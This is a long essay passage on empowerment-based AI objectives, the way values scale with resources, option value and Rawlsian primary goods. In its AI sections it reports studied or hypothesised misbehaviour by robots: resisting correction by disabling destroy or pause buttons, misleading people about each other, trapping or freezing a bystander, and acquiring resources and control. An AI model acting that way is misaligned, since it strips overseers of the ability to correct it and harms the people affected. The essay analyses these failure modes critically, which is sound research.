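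Suppose each action has only one possible result, and the agent can bring about n results that it can tell apart. If it picks each result equally often, an observer starts with log₂ n bits of uncertainty about the choice, and seeing the result removes all of it. Empowerment is then log₂ n bits. A prisoner whose every action leads to the same bare cell has one possible result and 0 bits of empowerment. Someone with a working light switch has two possible results and 1 bit, and someone with two switches for two lamps has four possible results and 2 bits.

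Empowerment is lower when control is unreliable. If pressing any of four buttons lights one of four lamps at random, four outcomes are possible but empowerment is zero, because the choice of button makes no difference. A switch that does the opposite of what its user wants one time in ten gives about 0.53 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit for a reliable switch.

Empowerment rises by one bit each time the number of outcomes doubles, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 is worth as much as going from two to four. It therefore rewards extra outcomes less than a plain count does, but it has no upper limit, whereas POWER with uniform rewards never exceeds 1. A machine with time to write to its memory and read it back gains a full bit of empowerment from each extra bit of storage, so it always has a reason to acquire more hardware, as does an agent that counts states.

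### From the machine's options to a person's

*AvE* (2020) applied the idea to the person a machine is helping. Assistants are usually built to infer a person's goal from their behaviour, which fails if the person doesn't act as the assistant's model predicts or if the list of candidate goals omits the right one. An assistant that increases the person's control over their surroundings needs no such list. The person still has to reach the goal, but the assistant "clears a path so they can get there on their own".

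*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) developed the approach further and describes its risks. The main risk arises when a person's goal would limit their ability to pursue other goals. A novelist who locks herself in her study to finish a book reduces her options, so an assistant that maximised them might keep unlocking the door. The paper also notes that designers must decide whom to empower, and that reversing one sign in the objective would produce a machine that minimises a person's empowerment. Its experiments used only simulated people.

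### Two people and a corridor

Until recently, these experiments usually involved one machine and one person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) added a bystander. In its small grid worlds, which contain walls and movable boxes, the machine serves the user but not the bystander. Each person earns a reward for reaching a star, in some versions after touching a key. Both can stand on the star at once, so one person's success doesn't prevent the other's.

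The researchers first trained the two simulated people alongside a machine that acted at random. They then fixed the people's behaviour and trained the machine to increase the user's options, without telling it either person's goal. They tried four measures of those options: an estimate of empowerment, the number of places the user could reach, and two measures of how widely the user's final positions varied. All four measures led to the same kind of problem in four environments.

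In the first, the user starts trapped in a corner and the machine can push and pull boxes. It learned to free the user by pushing a box into a corridor, which trapped the bystander. Yang and colleagues point out that the user would have done equally well if the machine had moved aside. The machine could have pulled the box back afterwards, but its objective gave it no reason to.

In the second environment, the machine could only push, so it helped the user less, but it harmed the bystander about as much. In the third, it had no body and could move any box. In the fourth, it could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did this more often as training went on. One likely reason is that a bystander who stands still can't get in the user's way.

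To see whether this depended on where people were going, the researchers made 110 versions of the first environment, moving only the key and the star. In 106 versions, the user's empowerment rose during training while the bystander's fell. In the other four, the star was in the corridor, where the machine couldn't block the way with the box.

All the versions share one room, which the researchers designed by hand to contain a bottleneck, and they say the effect doesn't occur in every layout. The 106 out of 110 is therefore not an estimate of how often such machines would harm bystanders. But the result does show that a machine's objective can put people in conflict even when their goals are compatible. Stavrianos had suspected that players who all want the same thing can all have as much power as possible at once. Here, one person lost power despite compatible goals, because the machine ignored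 goals and the corridor was narrow.

The obvious remedy is to have the machine maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In the main text, Yang and colleagues report that this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the others. Their appendix lists 51 layouts with a rise and 55 without, which would make it 48%. Where the bystander's empowerment rose, it was about 2% higher than with a machine acting at random. Across all 106 layouts, the bystander's reward went up and the user's went down, compared with a machine that served only the user.

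Yang and colleagues take the user's loss as a sign that protecting bystanders may mean helping users less, and they suspect that penalties for side effects have the same drawback. But the joint objective also lowered the user's reward in the original layout, where they say the machine could have freed the user without blocking anyone, so that layout didn't require the trade-off. The trade-off may come from the measure, which rewards general freedom of movement rather than progress towards the star, or from what the machine managed to learn.

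### Adding up people's options

A sum of bits can also favour sacrificing someone. It ranks giving one person 1,024 options and another only one above giving them four each, because 10 bits is more than 4. In their August 2025 paper *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham built an aggregate meant to prevent this.

They begin with one person and a wide list of goals that the person might have, where reaching a goal means getting the world into one of a certain set of states. The robot estimates the probability V that the person would reach each goal if they had it, allowing for mistakes, habits and what they expect other people to do. It then combines the goals:

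X = Σ V²

power in bits = log₂ X

If someone can choose with certainty between two towns, X is 2 and they have 1 bit of power. If they can only choose between two tickets, each leading with equal chance to either of a different pair of towns, there are four goals, each achievable with probability 1/2. X is then 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and they have 0 bits of power. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. The designers still choose which goals to list, and so how much weight each kind of future gets.

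The second step combines people. At each moment the robot receives

U = −(Σ 1/X)^η

where the sum runs over everyone and η is slightly above 1. Because each person contributes 1/X, those with few options dominate the total:

| Reliable options of two people | Sum of bits (higher is better) | Sum of 1/X (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 8 and 2 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
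| 1,024 and 1 | 10 | 1.001 |

The last two rows show the property Heitzig and Potham wanted most. If two people have two options each, nothing the robot could give one of them would make up for leaving the other with only one option.

Finally, the robot adds up U over all future steps, discounting later ones. Setting η above 1 makes it somewhat reluctant to leave everyone with little now in return for plenty later. The robot also maximises "softly", taking better-scoring actions more often without always taking the best. Heitzig and Potham hope this limits the damage if the measure misses something important about power.

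Their only experiment put one robot and one simulated person in a small grid, with a locked door between the person and the rest of the space. The person's goal was to reach a particular green square, but the robot didn't have this information and counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

This result modestly supports the idea that a machine can help without guessing people's goals. The robot acquired something, but used it to open a door for somebody else. Because only one person was present, the experiment couldn't test how the objective aggregates across people, which was meant to account for bystanders. A natural next experiment would test the same objective in the room with the corridor.

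Even a good result in a small grid would leave out most of what matters in a society. Simulated people with fixed behaviour can't object, bargain, form a union, change the machine's instructions or build a second corridor. One clear failure in a grid is enough to refute the claim that an objective is harmless, but grids are much less useful for showing that an objective is safe among millions of people who own things, compete for them and react to what the machine does.

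### What the 2026 paper proves

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which Heitzig and Potham published in August 2026, replaces many of the earlier design choices with axioms and proves which formulas satisfy them. It contains no experiments. Some of the axioms are familiar from welfare economics. One requires that it not matter which person is which. Another requires that the total improve when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their positions. A less usual axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population change nothing, so that the robot attends to people who lack power.

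The axioms do not fix the number ξ, which sets how strongly the aggregate protects the weakest. Each person now contributes 1/X^ξ, and the earlier version had ξ = 1. A corollary shows that no gain to k other people who start with two options each can outweigh taking one person's last choice, provided that k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ at 1, this covers only one other person, and the robot would take someone's last choice if doing so raised two others from two options each to five. Protecting one person against gains to eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some of their axioms may look extreme, and defend them by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights.

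The paper then derives how such a robot would behave in several toy situations, each with one person:

- **Menus.** People make more mistakes when they have more to choose from, so the robot doesn't offer as many choices as possible. Somebody who picks what they want 95% of the time from two items would get a menu of about 18. Past that point, extra items reduce the person's power, which can't happen under Kreps's formula because it assumes that people always pick the best item.
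- **Confirmation.** If a patient person gives the wrong order one time in ten, the robot asks once whether they meant it. Asking raises their discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time would lower it slightly. The 2025 paper, which counted the cost of delay differently, had the robot ask twice.
- **Commitments.** If it can, the robot binds itself in advance to the plan it would have followed anyway, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. It gives up options of its own to increase theirs. The proof assumes a perfectly rational person.

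The result on correction is less reassuring. Suppose a person has one button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it, and the robot can disable either. Under most of the settings considered, it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end the help it gives. It usually leaves the pause button working, but not if it expects people to press it too often or if its help is worth too much. In one numerical case, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot then leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about once in eleven steps.

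So the more often people want to stop the robot, the more reason it has to prevent them. The model also assumes that the robot is helping and that people press the buttons with fixed probabilities. The robot therefore cannot distinguish someone who presses pause because it is doing harm from someone who presses at random. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules avoid this problem by requiring respect for oversight without deriving it from a calculation of what benefits people.

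In a worked example in the 2025 paper, the robot is similarly paternalistic about people's own irreversible choices. It can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill is an extra option, but taking it ends nearly all the others. When the person has about a hundred options and the robot is far-sighted, it hands over the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at any step is below roughly one in a million.

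Heitzig and Potham also expect some behaviours that the 2026 paper lists as hypotheses. One is that the robot might mislead people about each other. The 2025 paper illustrates this with a game in which each player does best to give way if the other will be stubborn. A robot that convinces both players that the other will be stubborn gets both to give way. These false beliefs improve the aggregate, because each player then has a three-in-four chance of reaching their goal, whereas with correct beliefs one would be certain to succeed and the other would have a one-in-three chance.

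### Does fairness curb acquisition?

The 2026 paper hypothesises that a robot dividing a fixed stock of resources between two people would usually split it equally. The earlier paper derives this for cases where each further unit of resources adds no more bits than the one before. The result can reverse if resources are useful only in bulk, as with a boat, half of which is of little use to anybody. For example, when a person's bits equal the square of their share, the robot gives everything to one of them.

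These calculations assume a fixed stock, so they don't show whether the robot would try to enlarge it. But the axioms require the aggregate to rise whenever one person's power rises and nobody else's falls. If the robot could safely open a new mine and use the proceeds to make someone's goals easier to reach, it would therefore have a reason to do so.

The formula does change how much risk the robot will take. Suppose a single person has 100 options, and the agent can take the earlier gamble, which would leave that person with either 1,000 options or only one. An agent that maximised expected empowerment would accept up to a 33% chance of failure, because 100 options are worth two-thirds as many bits as 1,000. An agent that maximised the expected value of Heitzig and Potham's score, with the settings from the key experiment, would accept only up to about 0.6%, which is lower even than the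 1.8% limit for POWER.

Although the robot is cautious about losses, it never treats people as having enough options. It chooses between actions by comparing the ratio of their scores, and doubling the number of goals that everyone can reliably reach improves the score by the same ratio however many they could reach before. With the same settings, if the robot can either double everyone's options permanently or leave them unchanged, it is about 45 times as likely to double them, whether people start with two options each or two billion. Fair aggregation therefore spreads the gains from acquisition and makes reckless acquisition less attractive, but safe acquisition stays just as attractive as people gain more options.

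It also leaves out the robot's own share of control. In another example from the 2025 paper, a robot opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls some aspect of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of them. The robot hands over those switches and keeps the rest, because passing on switches that nobody can use would delay the next box. If each box holds ten switches and people can read four, then after a hundred boxes the people control 400 aspects of the world and the robot controls 600. The robot's own power was never one of its goals, and in this version it doesn't use the switches it keeps. Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether this is a problem if people's power keeps growing too.

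People's dependence on the robot would become a problem if it later malfunctioned or somebody changed its objective. One proposal is to have the robot plan as if there were a small chance that it will one day start acting at random, or even start minimising people's power. That would give the robot a reason not to let people depend on it too much.

Heitzig and Potham also describe using the same measure in a way that is closer to the protective reading. The robot would pursue some other task, but could take an action only if it expected people's long-run aggregate power to be at least as high as if their present power continued. This rule permits the robot to open the mine but gives it no standing reason to. If people's power were going to fall without its help, the robot might still have to acquire resources to prevent that. Heitzig and Potham also warn that limits of this kind may be impossible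 to satisfy.

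## Which values gain most when options and resources grow?

Heitzig and Potham's robot would open a new mine to serve goals that people might have, though their actual goals may need much less. Someone who already gets everything they want from the old mine would gain nothing from a new one, and could lose a great deal if opening it caused a disaster.

### Ten units or a thousand

Imagine a society with 10 units of resources and two groups of people. The villagers want to live quietly in their valley. That takes 10 units, and more would add nothing, so their value is satiable. The founders want to start as many flourishing communities as possible. Every unit helps them equally, up to 1,000 units, so their value is scope-sensitive. A new technology would raise the society's resources to 1,000 units, but it has a 5% risk of destroying everything.

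The table shows how fully each group could expect to realise its value if it received all the resources, as a percentage of the most it could ever want.

| | Keep 10 units | Use the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 100 | 95 |
| Founders | 1 | 95 |

The villagers lose a twentieth of what they had, while the founders' prospects improve 95-fold. The founders would take the gamble at any risk below 99%, but the villagers would refuse it even at a risk of one in a million, because they gain nothing if it succeeds. These percentages don't show whose interests matter more. Adding them up would favour the technology by 190 to 101, but that assumes complete success is worth the same to both groups.

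The villagers would favour growth in some cases. If the society had only 5 units, they would have 50% of what they wanted, and they would want the technology too. They would also want it if their 10 units already faced more than a 5% risk, from an invasion for instance, and the new resources would remove that risk. Few real wants are completely met. If 10 units gave the villagers 99% of what they wanted and 1,000 units gave them the rest, they would accept a risk of up to 1%.

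The same gamble can test the earlier measures of options. Suppose each unit of resources gives a person one destination they can reliably reach, and the disaster leaves them with only one destination.

| Who decides | Highest acceptable risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Villagers | 0% |
| Agent maximising Heitzig and Potham's score, with the earlier settings | 8% |
| Agent maximising POWER, with uniform rewards | 18% |
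| Agent maximising empowerment | 67% |
| Founders | 99% |
| Agent maximising the number of destinations | 99% |

At a risk of 5%, all four agents would use the technology, as the founders want, although none of them cares about flourishing communities. The two most cautious agents accept less risk as people's options grow, and they would have refused a 5% risk in the earlier gamble, which started from 100 destinations. An agent following the protective reading would refuse the technology unless doing nothing put the society in similar danger.

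### How much is enough?

The two kinds of value differ much more when the resources are galaxies. In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. For someone who values resources in proportion to their quantity, an ideal society filling the Milky Way would therefore achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible. That person would turn down a guaranteed utopia confined to the solar system for a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this can seem fanatical, which is one reason to think that value has an upper limit.

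Even if a value has an upper limit, a modest amount of resources may not be enough, because the limit may apply to the value of the whole universe. If the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly, so each unit of resources it gains adds nearly the same value, even if returns diminish as the total grows. Suppose value grows with the square root of resources. If humanity's resources are all there is, going from 10 units to 1,000 makes things 10 times better. But if the rest of the universe already has a million units, humanity's first 10 add about 0.005 and 1,000 add about 0.5. Having 100 times the resources then adds about 100 times the value, the same ratio as for the founders. A modest amount of resources can satisfy a value only if the value concerns a limited domain, such as one valley or the difference humanity makes, and has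 a low enough limit there.

One person can also have both kinds of value. In a model from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, 10 billion people have $10,000 each. They spend the first $400 on basic goods, where each extra unit matters less to them, and the other $9,600 on personal projects, such as simulated copies of themselves, which they value in proportion to the amount they get. With only $300, they would spend everything on the basics, and an observer would see no sign of the second kind of value. So the modest wants of most people today are weak evidence of what they would want if they were thousands of times richer.

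### Dividing the near from the far

The villagers and the founders don't have to compete for the same resources. Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* describes a future in which resources near Earth serve everyday values, such as raising children and going to parties, and distant galaxies serve "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Everyday values need little space but depend on particular places, while exotic values need a great deal of space, almost regardless of where it is.

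Nardo illustrates the gain with two formulas, in which x is the share of near resources that goes to the exotic value and y is the share of distant resources that does.

everyday score = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

exotic score = x + 100y

Each side cares 100 times more about one kind of resource than about the other, and would score 101 if it had everything.

| Division | Everyday score | Exotic score |
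|---|---|---|
| Half of each kind to each side | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Near to everyday, distant to exotic | 100 | 100 |
| Distant to everyday, near to exotic | 1 | 1 |

Specialising nearly doubles both scores. Nardo points out that Nash bargaining, a standard theory in which the two sides choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, also leads to this result if they would get the equal split without an agreement.

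The compromise also compares well with fighting. Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, suggests that rivals with different values may both expect to do better by compromising than by competing for everything. With Nardo's numbers, a war that each side has an even chance of winning is worth 50.5 to each, before subtracting losses from the fighting. A side should prefer the compromise, which is worth 100 for certain, unless its chance of winning is above about 99%. A side that strong could take nearly everything, so the compromise is least secure when one actor is far ahead of the rest.

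In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a similar division between a majority with common-sense values and a smaller group of total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia, and the utilitarians get all the other galaxies within reach. Each group gets very nearly the best future it could have, and the utilitarians give up only one galaxy in 20 billion. A small minority could also gain from other kinds of trade. For example, if most people cared little about the welfare of digital minds and could improve it cheaply, the few who cared a lot could pay them to do so.

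If the villagers' society wins its gamble and has 1,000 units, it can follow the same plan. The villagers take 10 units and are 100% satisfied, while the founders take 990 and are 99% satisfied. But this division doesn't address the villagers' complaint, which was about the risk. Before the gamble, their expected satisfaction is only 95%, and no share of the winnings can make up the difference because they already have all they want.

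The founders can still offer the villagers safety. A slower version of the technology might produce 970 units at a risk of 0.1%. The villagers could then expect 99.9, and the founders, with 960 units if all goes well, could expect 95.9 instead of 94.1. Both groups prefer the slower version to the fast one, if they leave aside what people alive now would lose from the delay. The villagers would still rather have no technology, though by a much smaller margin.

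### Does abundance make people less greedy?

Eric Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that the prospect of enormous growth weakens the motive to seize resources. If AI could multiply everyone's resources a thousandfold, getting a reasonable share would matter far more to most people than getting the largest share, and trying to take the largest share could start a conflict that destroys these gains.

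In a numerical example, two actors each hold half of present resources. Either can agree to an equal share of a larger total or try to seize 90% of it. For simplicity, an actor that tries and fails keeps what it has today. The table shows how likely success must be for the attempt to be worthwhile, first for an actor who values every doubling of resources equally, then for one who values every additional unit equally.

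| Growth in the total | Values every doubling equally | Values resources in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 29% |
| Thousandfold | 92% | 56% |

Abundance calms the first actor a great deal and the second much less. With further growth, the first actor's figure approaches 100%, but the second's never rises above 56%. Drexler's argument therefore works best for people whose wants taper off, and these people were already the easiest to satisfy.

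It also depends on actors considering the total gain at once, as Drexler acknowledges. Seventeen successive increases of 50% multiply resources almost a thousandfold, but an actor who considers them one at a time faces the 41% threshold at every step. Drexler adds that some people care about their rank, a problem that greater wealth for all can only partly ease. People who want power over others are even harder to accommodate. Drexler thinks secure defences are possible even between very unequal actors, so one actor's wealth need not threaten another, but leaves the argument for this to further work.

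### What the compromise needs

Nardo puts the likelihood of the stratified utopia at only about 5%, the product of four rough guesses: 75% that resources go to whoever values them most, 50% that both kinds of value have comparable influence, 45% that they still want different things when the resources are divided, and 30% that the division lasts. The last guess is the lowest because a group that comes to want its neighbour's resources may try to take them. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about enforcement, since superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible and good bargains easy to find.

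Contracts can't stop people from wanting more before they sign. Nardo mentions someone with ordinary tastes who tells an AI to make as much money as possible, and so sends it after distant galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that compromise might be easier now, while many people could get most of what they want from goods they soon have enough of. Once people are very rich, their remaining wants may grow in proportion to resources, like the personal projects in Forethought's model, and be much harder to satisfy. Keeping options open while resources grow could therefore mean missing the easiest time to compromise.

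The division also assumes that neither side minds what the other does. Some people might see settling other star systems as a moral catastrophe and want most of the cosmos to remain a nature reserve. Subtracting 60y from Nardo's everyday score represents their view, since their score then falls by 60 points if the exotic side uses all the distant resources. They score 40 under the specialised division and 20.5 under the equal split. They would still sign the contract, but they could have scored 100 if nobody had ever been able to reach the distant galaxies. A bargain can therefore leave both sides better off than no bargain would, but still leave one of them much worse off than before the options grew.

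Some disputes are about a single place, so having more galaxies doesn't help either side. Nardo gives the example of people who would mourn if nobody built the Third Temple on Jerusalem's Temple Mount, and others who would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it.

Two groups with scope-sensitive values may find little to trade, because each wants all the resources. They could look for a "hybrid good" that satisfies both, such as a society of beings who are very blissful and very wise. But if each group controls one galaxy and both use their galaxies for a perfect hybrid, each gets two galaxies' worth of value instead of one, so trade at most doubles what they have. Trade can be even harder between groups whose values seem similar. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment.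 Claudia can probably make a better deal with either of them than they can with each other.

In Forethought's model of moral public goods, such groups can do better if they value something in common. Suppose a million people own a galaxy each, and each of them values personal projects 1,000 times as much as a shared good that everybody values a little. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of it instead of one galaxy of projects, which each of them values 1,000 times as much. But everyone would prefer to carry on with their own projects while the others switch. Forethought found this free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent with voluntary contracts, and is more hopeful about governments that can tax people to pay for what they vote for.

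Threats could undo much of the benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a case in which Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats themselves, and so lose most of their resources to those who do.

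MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not looked into threats in depth, but their provisional conclusions depend heavily on whether people carry them out. They call a future mostly great if it achieves more than half the value of the best future humanity could realistically reach. If people use even a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats, they think a mostly great future is likely only on views that put an upper limit on value, weigh bad things against good ones before applying the limit, and don't give bad things much extra weight. If people can prevent such threats, they think it is likely on all views except those on which value grows in proportion to resources.

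They also worry that if a few people hold all the power, no one may represent the best moral views in bargaining, and that if decisions go by majority vote, the majority may ban things that matter enormously to a minority. They still think it is worth setting aside a small fraction of resources for the views that are easy to satisfy, because this would take very little in cosmic terms.

### Views focused on preventing suffering

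So far, extra resources have been useful or at worst useless to the people who control them. But some moral views, which Lukas Gloor calls downside-focused in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, are mainly about preventing bad things. As far as anyone knows, all the suffering in the observable universe is on Earth, so on these views there is much more to lose than to gain from spreading beyond it.

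Suppose that 1% of a society's resources always ends up sustaining lives of misery. With 10 units of resources, that means 0.1 units of misery. With 1,000, it means 10, or an expected 9.5 after allowing for the chance of disaster. So the technology that improves the founders' prospects 95-fold also increases expected suffering by the same factor. A downside-focused view can be as scope-sensitive as the founders' view and still reach the opposite conclusion about the technology.

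Gloor accepts that a flawless paradise spread over many galaxies would not be bad on downside-focused views. But getting there involves risks, so people who hold strongly downside-focused views may prefer a small paradise on Earth. Gloor guesses that an expansion with nearly as much happiness as possible is about 40 times less likely than one with much less happiness.

Other views are sensitive to even small amounts of harm. Some cap the good and count the bad separately, so once the good is near its cap, further growth mostly adds to the bad. *No Easy Eutopia* calculates that on one natural version of this view, using one in 10²² resources for something bad would prevent a mostly great future.

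These views also cast doubt on the usual case for keeping options open. Kreps's formula assumes that whoever chooses will never pick a terrible item from the menu, but real choosers are less reliable. If we add an item worth −1,000 to a menu worth 10, and there is a 2% chance that somebody picks it, the menu is now worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000, or −10.2. Keeping every future available includes keeping the terrible ones, which the person who eventually chooses might pick out of indifference, cruelty or carelessness.

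One argument for preventing extinction is that later generations could decide, with more knowledge, whether settling space would be good. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that "option value doesn't help in the cases where it is most needed", and illustrate this with invented numbers for the value of settling space.

| Moral view that reflection would support | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
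|---|---|---|
| Preventing the bad comes first | −100 | −10 |
| Creating the good matters too | −5 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Good people who discover that the first view is right can stay at home, which turns the −10 into 0 and raises the average to −1.25. The option not to settle is therefore worth 2.5. If the indifferent people also stayed at home, the average would be 25. Almost all the harm is in the left-hand column, where nobody uses the option not to settle.

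Gloor makes the same point about strategy. People who leave the prevention of suffering to wise descendants are planning for the future where a plan is least needed, because wise and altruistic people would avoid most of the harm anyway. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects several such arguments and concludes that people should put some effort into preventing the worst outcomes now. It explicitly does not recommend making extinction more likely.

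A reader commenting on that post asks whose options would be kept open. The reader would trust option value more if it preserved their own options, because humanity as a whole might choose something the reader finds horrifying, such as harsh punishment of outsiders. Few people would be reassured if machines that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips first reflected at length on whether to make them green or blue.

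### Could better-informed successors prevent the harm?

Defenders of option value can reply that capable successors might also relieve suffering that nobody could otherwise reach. Those successors might discover that the universe already contains many beings who matter morally and are in a bad state. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare this possible relief with the new cruelty successors might cause, using what they call wild guesses. They give the discovery a 20% chance and assume that a quarter of altruistic resources would then go towards reducing the existing harm. They also assume that successors spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on cruel ones. On these figures, successors would be expected to spend about 5% of the combined resources for both aims on reducing existing harm, and about 2.5% on new cruelty.

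On these figures, successors would prevent twice as much harm as they deliberately caused. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this an upper bound, since the universe may contain less suffering than successors could relieve. The estimate also depends heavily on guesses. If the chance of the discovery were 10% instead of 20%, the harm prevented and the harm deliberately caused would be about equal. The estimate also assumes that harm done by accident or indifference cancels out on average, although indifferent people cause most of the harm in the table.

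Gloor grants part of the reply, accepting that some risks will remain even after long reflection and that people who know more about the universe might find that failing to act is more dangerous than it now seems. Gloor thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, but not a top priority for someone who sees only a small chance that views that value creating happy lives are correct.

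The protective reading can accommodate more of the objection than the maximising reading, because the ability to stop can count as one of the options worth protecting. That would rule out any expansion that nobody could later reverse. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom the post on option value quotes, warns that the distances between settled star systems could make it very hard for them to coordinate on preventing suffering, or on anything else. Humanity would therefore need to protect this option before the first ships leave. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that a civilisation can hold back only if it can prevent every one of its members from starting, so even the option to stay at home may require somebody to have a great deal of power.

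## Does the usefulness of resources for almost any goal make option preservation neutral?

An advocate of growth can admit that it helps the founders more than the villagers and still claim that it is neutral between final values. A ship's crew who can't agree where to sail can still agree to mend the hull, fill the water tanks and buy better charts, because these help them reach any port. Similarly, nearly every final value seems easier to promote in a rich, knowledgeable and safe society. People who want cathedrals need builders, those who want to end malaria need laboratories, and those who want to protect whales need patrol boats. Humanity could therefore secure wealth, knowledge and safety first and argue about their use afterwards.

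The instrumental convergence thesis rests on the same observation, that very different goals require the same means. This observation is a reason for caution about machines, but it looks like a basis for agreement among people with different values.

### Primary goods for people and for societies

In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1971) used this idea to explain how people with different values could agree on principles of justice. He asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own class, talents or idea of a good life. This "veil of ignorance" stops anyone from choosing principles that favour themselves, but people who don't know what they want still need some basis for choosing. Rawls argued that they would seek primary goods, which a rational person wants whatever else they want. Some of these come mainly from nature, such as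 health and vigour, intelligence and imagination. Society provides the others: basic rights and freedoms, power and opportunity, income and wealth, and the "social bases of self-respect", the conditions that support people's sense of their own worth.

MacAskill's viatopia essay for Forethought extends the idea to whole societies. Societal primary goods are things that would benefit a society whatever futures its members were aiming for. The essay suggests five:

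- material abundance
- advanced science and technology
- enough coordination to prevent wars and other contests that destroy more than anyone gains
- the capacity to benefit from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

MacAskill lists preserving optionality separately from the five, alongside reflection and good collective decision-making, as a condition that helps a society steer towards the best futures. So he doesn't argue that the usefulness of abundance makes keeping options open neutral. But someone who holds the maximising reading could argue this, since abundance and technology make more futures reachable.

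Humanity's uncertainty about what is good resembles a veil of ignorance, but the step from individuals to societies is less secure. Each fishing crew catches more with a bigger net, but if all the crews get bigger nets, the fish may run out. Likewise, even if each group would do better with more resources of its own, it doesn't follow that each would do better if every group had more.

### The objections of 1973

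Thomas Nagel, reviewing Rawls's book in 1973, accepted that primary goods serve many plans of life but objected that they serve some much better than others. Primary goods are less useful to people who think a good life is possible only in a particular kind of society. Adrian Piper, in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, summarises Nagel's fear that when the veil of ignorance lifts, people may find they have committed themselves to social arrangements that violate their deepest convictions.

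For example, a mountaineer can buy boots and a plane ticket. Someone who wants to live among neighbours who farm together and raise one another's children can't buy that life, because it depends on what the neighbours want. Doubling everyone's income would help the mountaineer, but the neighbours might use the money to move away.

Adina Schwartz's *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973) suggested that some people might be better off with less. In Piper's summary, Schwartz argued that choosers who prefer more primary goods to fewer would help create a society based on preferring more wealth to less. Someone who then discovered she was a socialist would find this society unacceptable. Giving her money away wouldn't solve her problem, because she would still live among people and institutions devoted to acquiring it.

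Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, explains why a defender of Rawls's original argument can't dismiss such people as rare exceptions. People behind the veil can safely aim for as many primary goods as possible only if no value they might turn out to hold conflicts with having more and outweighs it. The veil hides their values, so they can't check whether they are among the exceptions.

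### Saving for a change of mind

In 1975 Allen Buchanan defended Rawls with an argument close to the usual case for option value. As Kis presents it, ideas of the good are as fallible as scientific theories, so a rational person will want to be able to revise them and act on the revised ideas. Freedom of speech helps people do the first, and wealth helps with the second because it is an extremely flexible asset.

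Kis agrees that people should admit they may be wrong, but denies that this gives everyone a reason to accumulate resources. He imagines an ascetic who believes that, with so much misery in the world, the only life worth living is to work hard and give away everything beyond bare subsistence. On Buchanan's argument, the ascetic should save in case he later becomes a hedonist. But if he earns 30,000 a year, needs 10,000 to live and saves 5,000, he gives away 15,000, a quarter less than he now thinks he must. Kis concludes that saving is not neutral for the ascetic, because it goes against his present beliefs.

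Kis seems to overstate the conflict. Somebody can be 90% sure of a moral view and still sensibly insure against the 10% chance that it is wrong, much as people insure houses that they don't expect to burn down. But this insurance requires a greater sacrifice from people with some values than from others. An ascetic who saves gives up part of what matters most to him, while a person who plans to build a cathedral in thirty years would be saving anyway.

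The ascetic also does not object to resources as such, since a higher income would let him give more. He objects to holding them in reserve, so his case counts more against keeping options open than against abundance. In another of Kis's examples, borrowed from Derek Parfit, a young Russian nobleman will one day inherit large estates. He intends to give the land to the peasants but expects to have become conservative by then. Because he distrusts his future self, he deliberately closes off the option of keeping the land by signing a document that gives it away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent.

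### How Rawls replied

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls partly anticipated the point about people who want less. He wrote that some might turn out not to want more primary goods, for religious or other reasons, but that nobody would force them to accept more. This reply addresses people who dislike having money, but not Schwartz's socialist, who dislikes what the pursuit of money does to her society.

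Rawls later changed the basis of the theory and conceded that the book had been at best ambiguous about it. He now defined primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens, rather than simply whatever it is rational to want. Citizens need to be able to develop a sense of justice, and to form, revise and pursue an idea of the good. The list of goods changed little, though it now named freedom of movement and free choice of occupation. Rawls no longer had to show that the goods strike a fair balance between worldviews. He claimed instead that they are fair to citizens, who may pursue any idea of the good that is compatible with justice.

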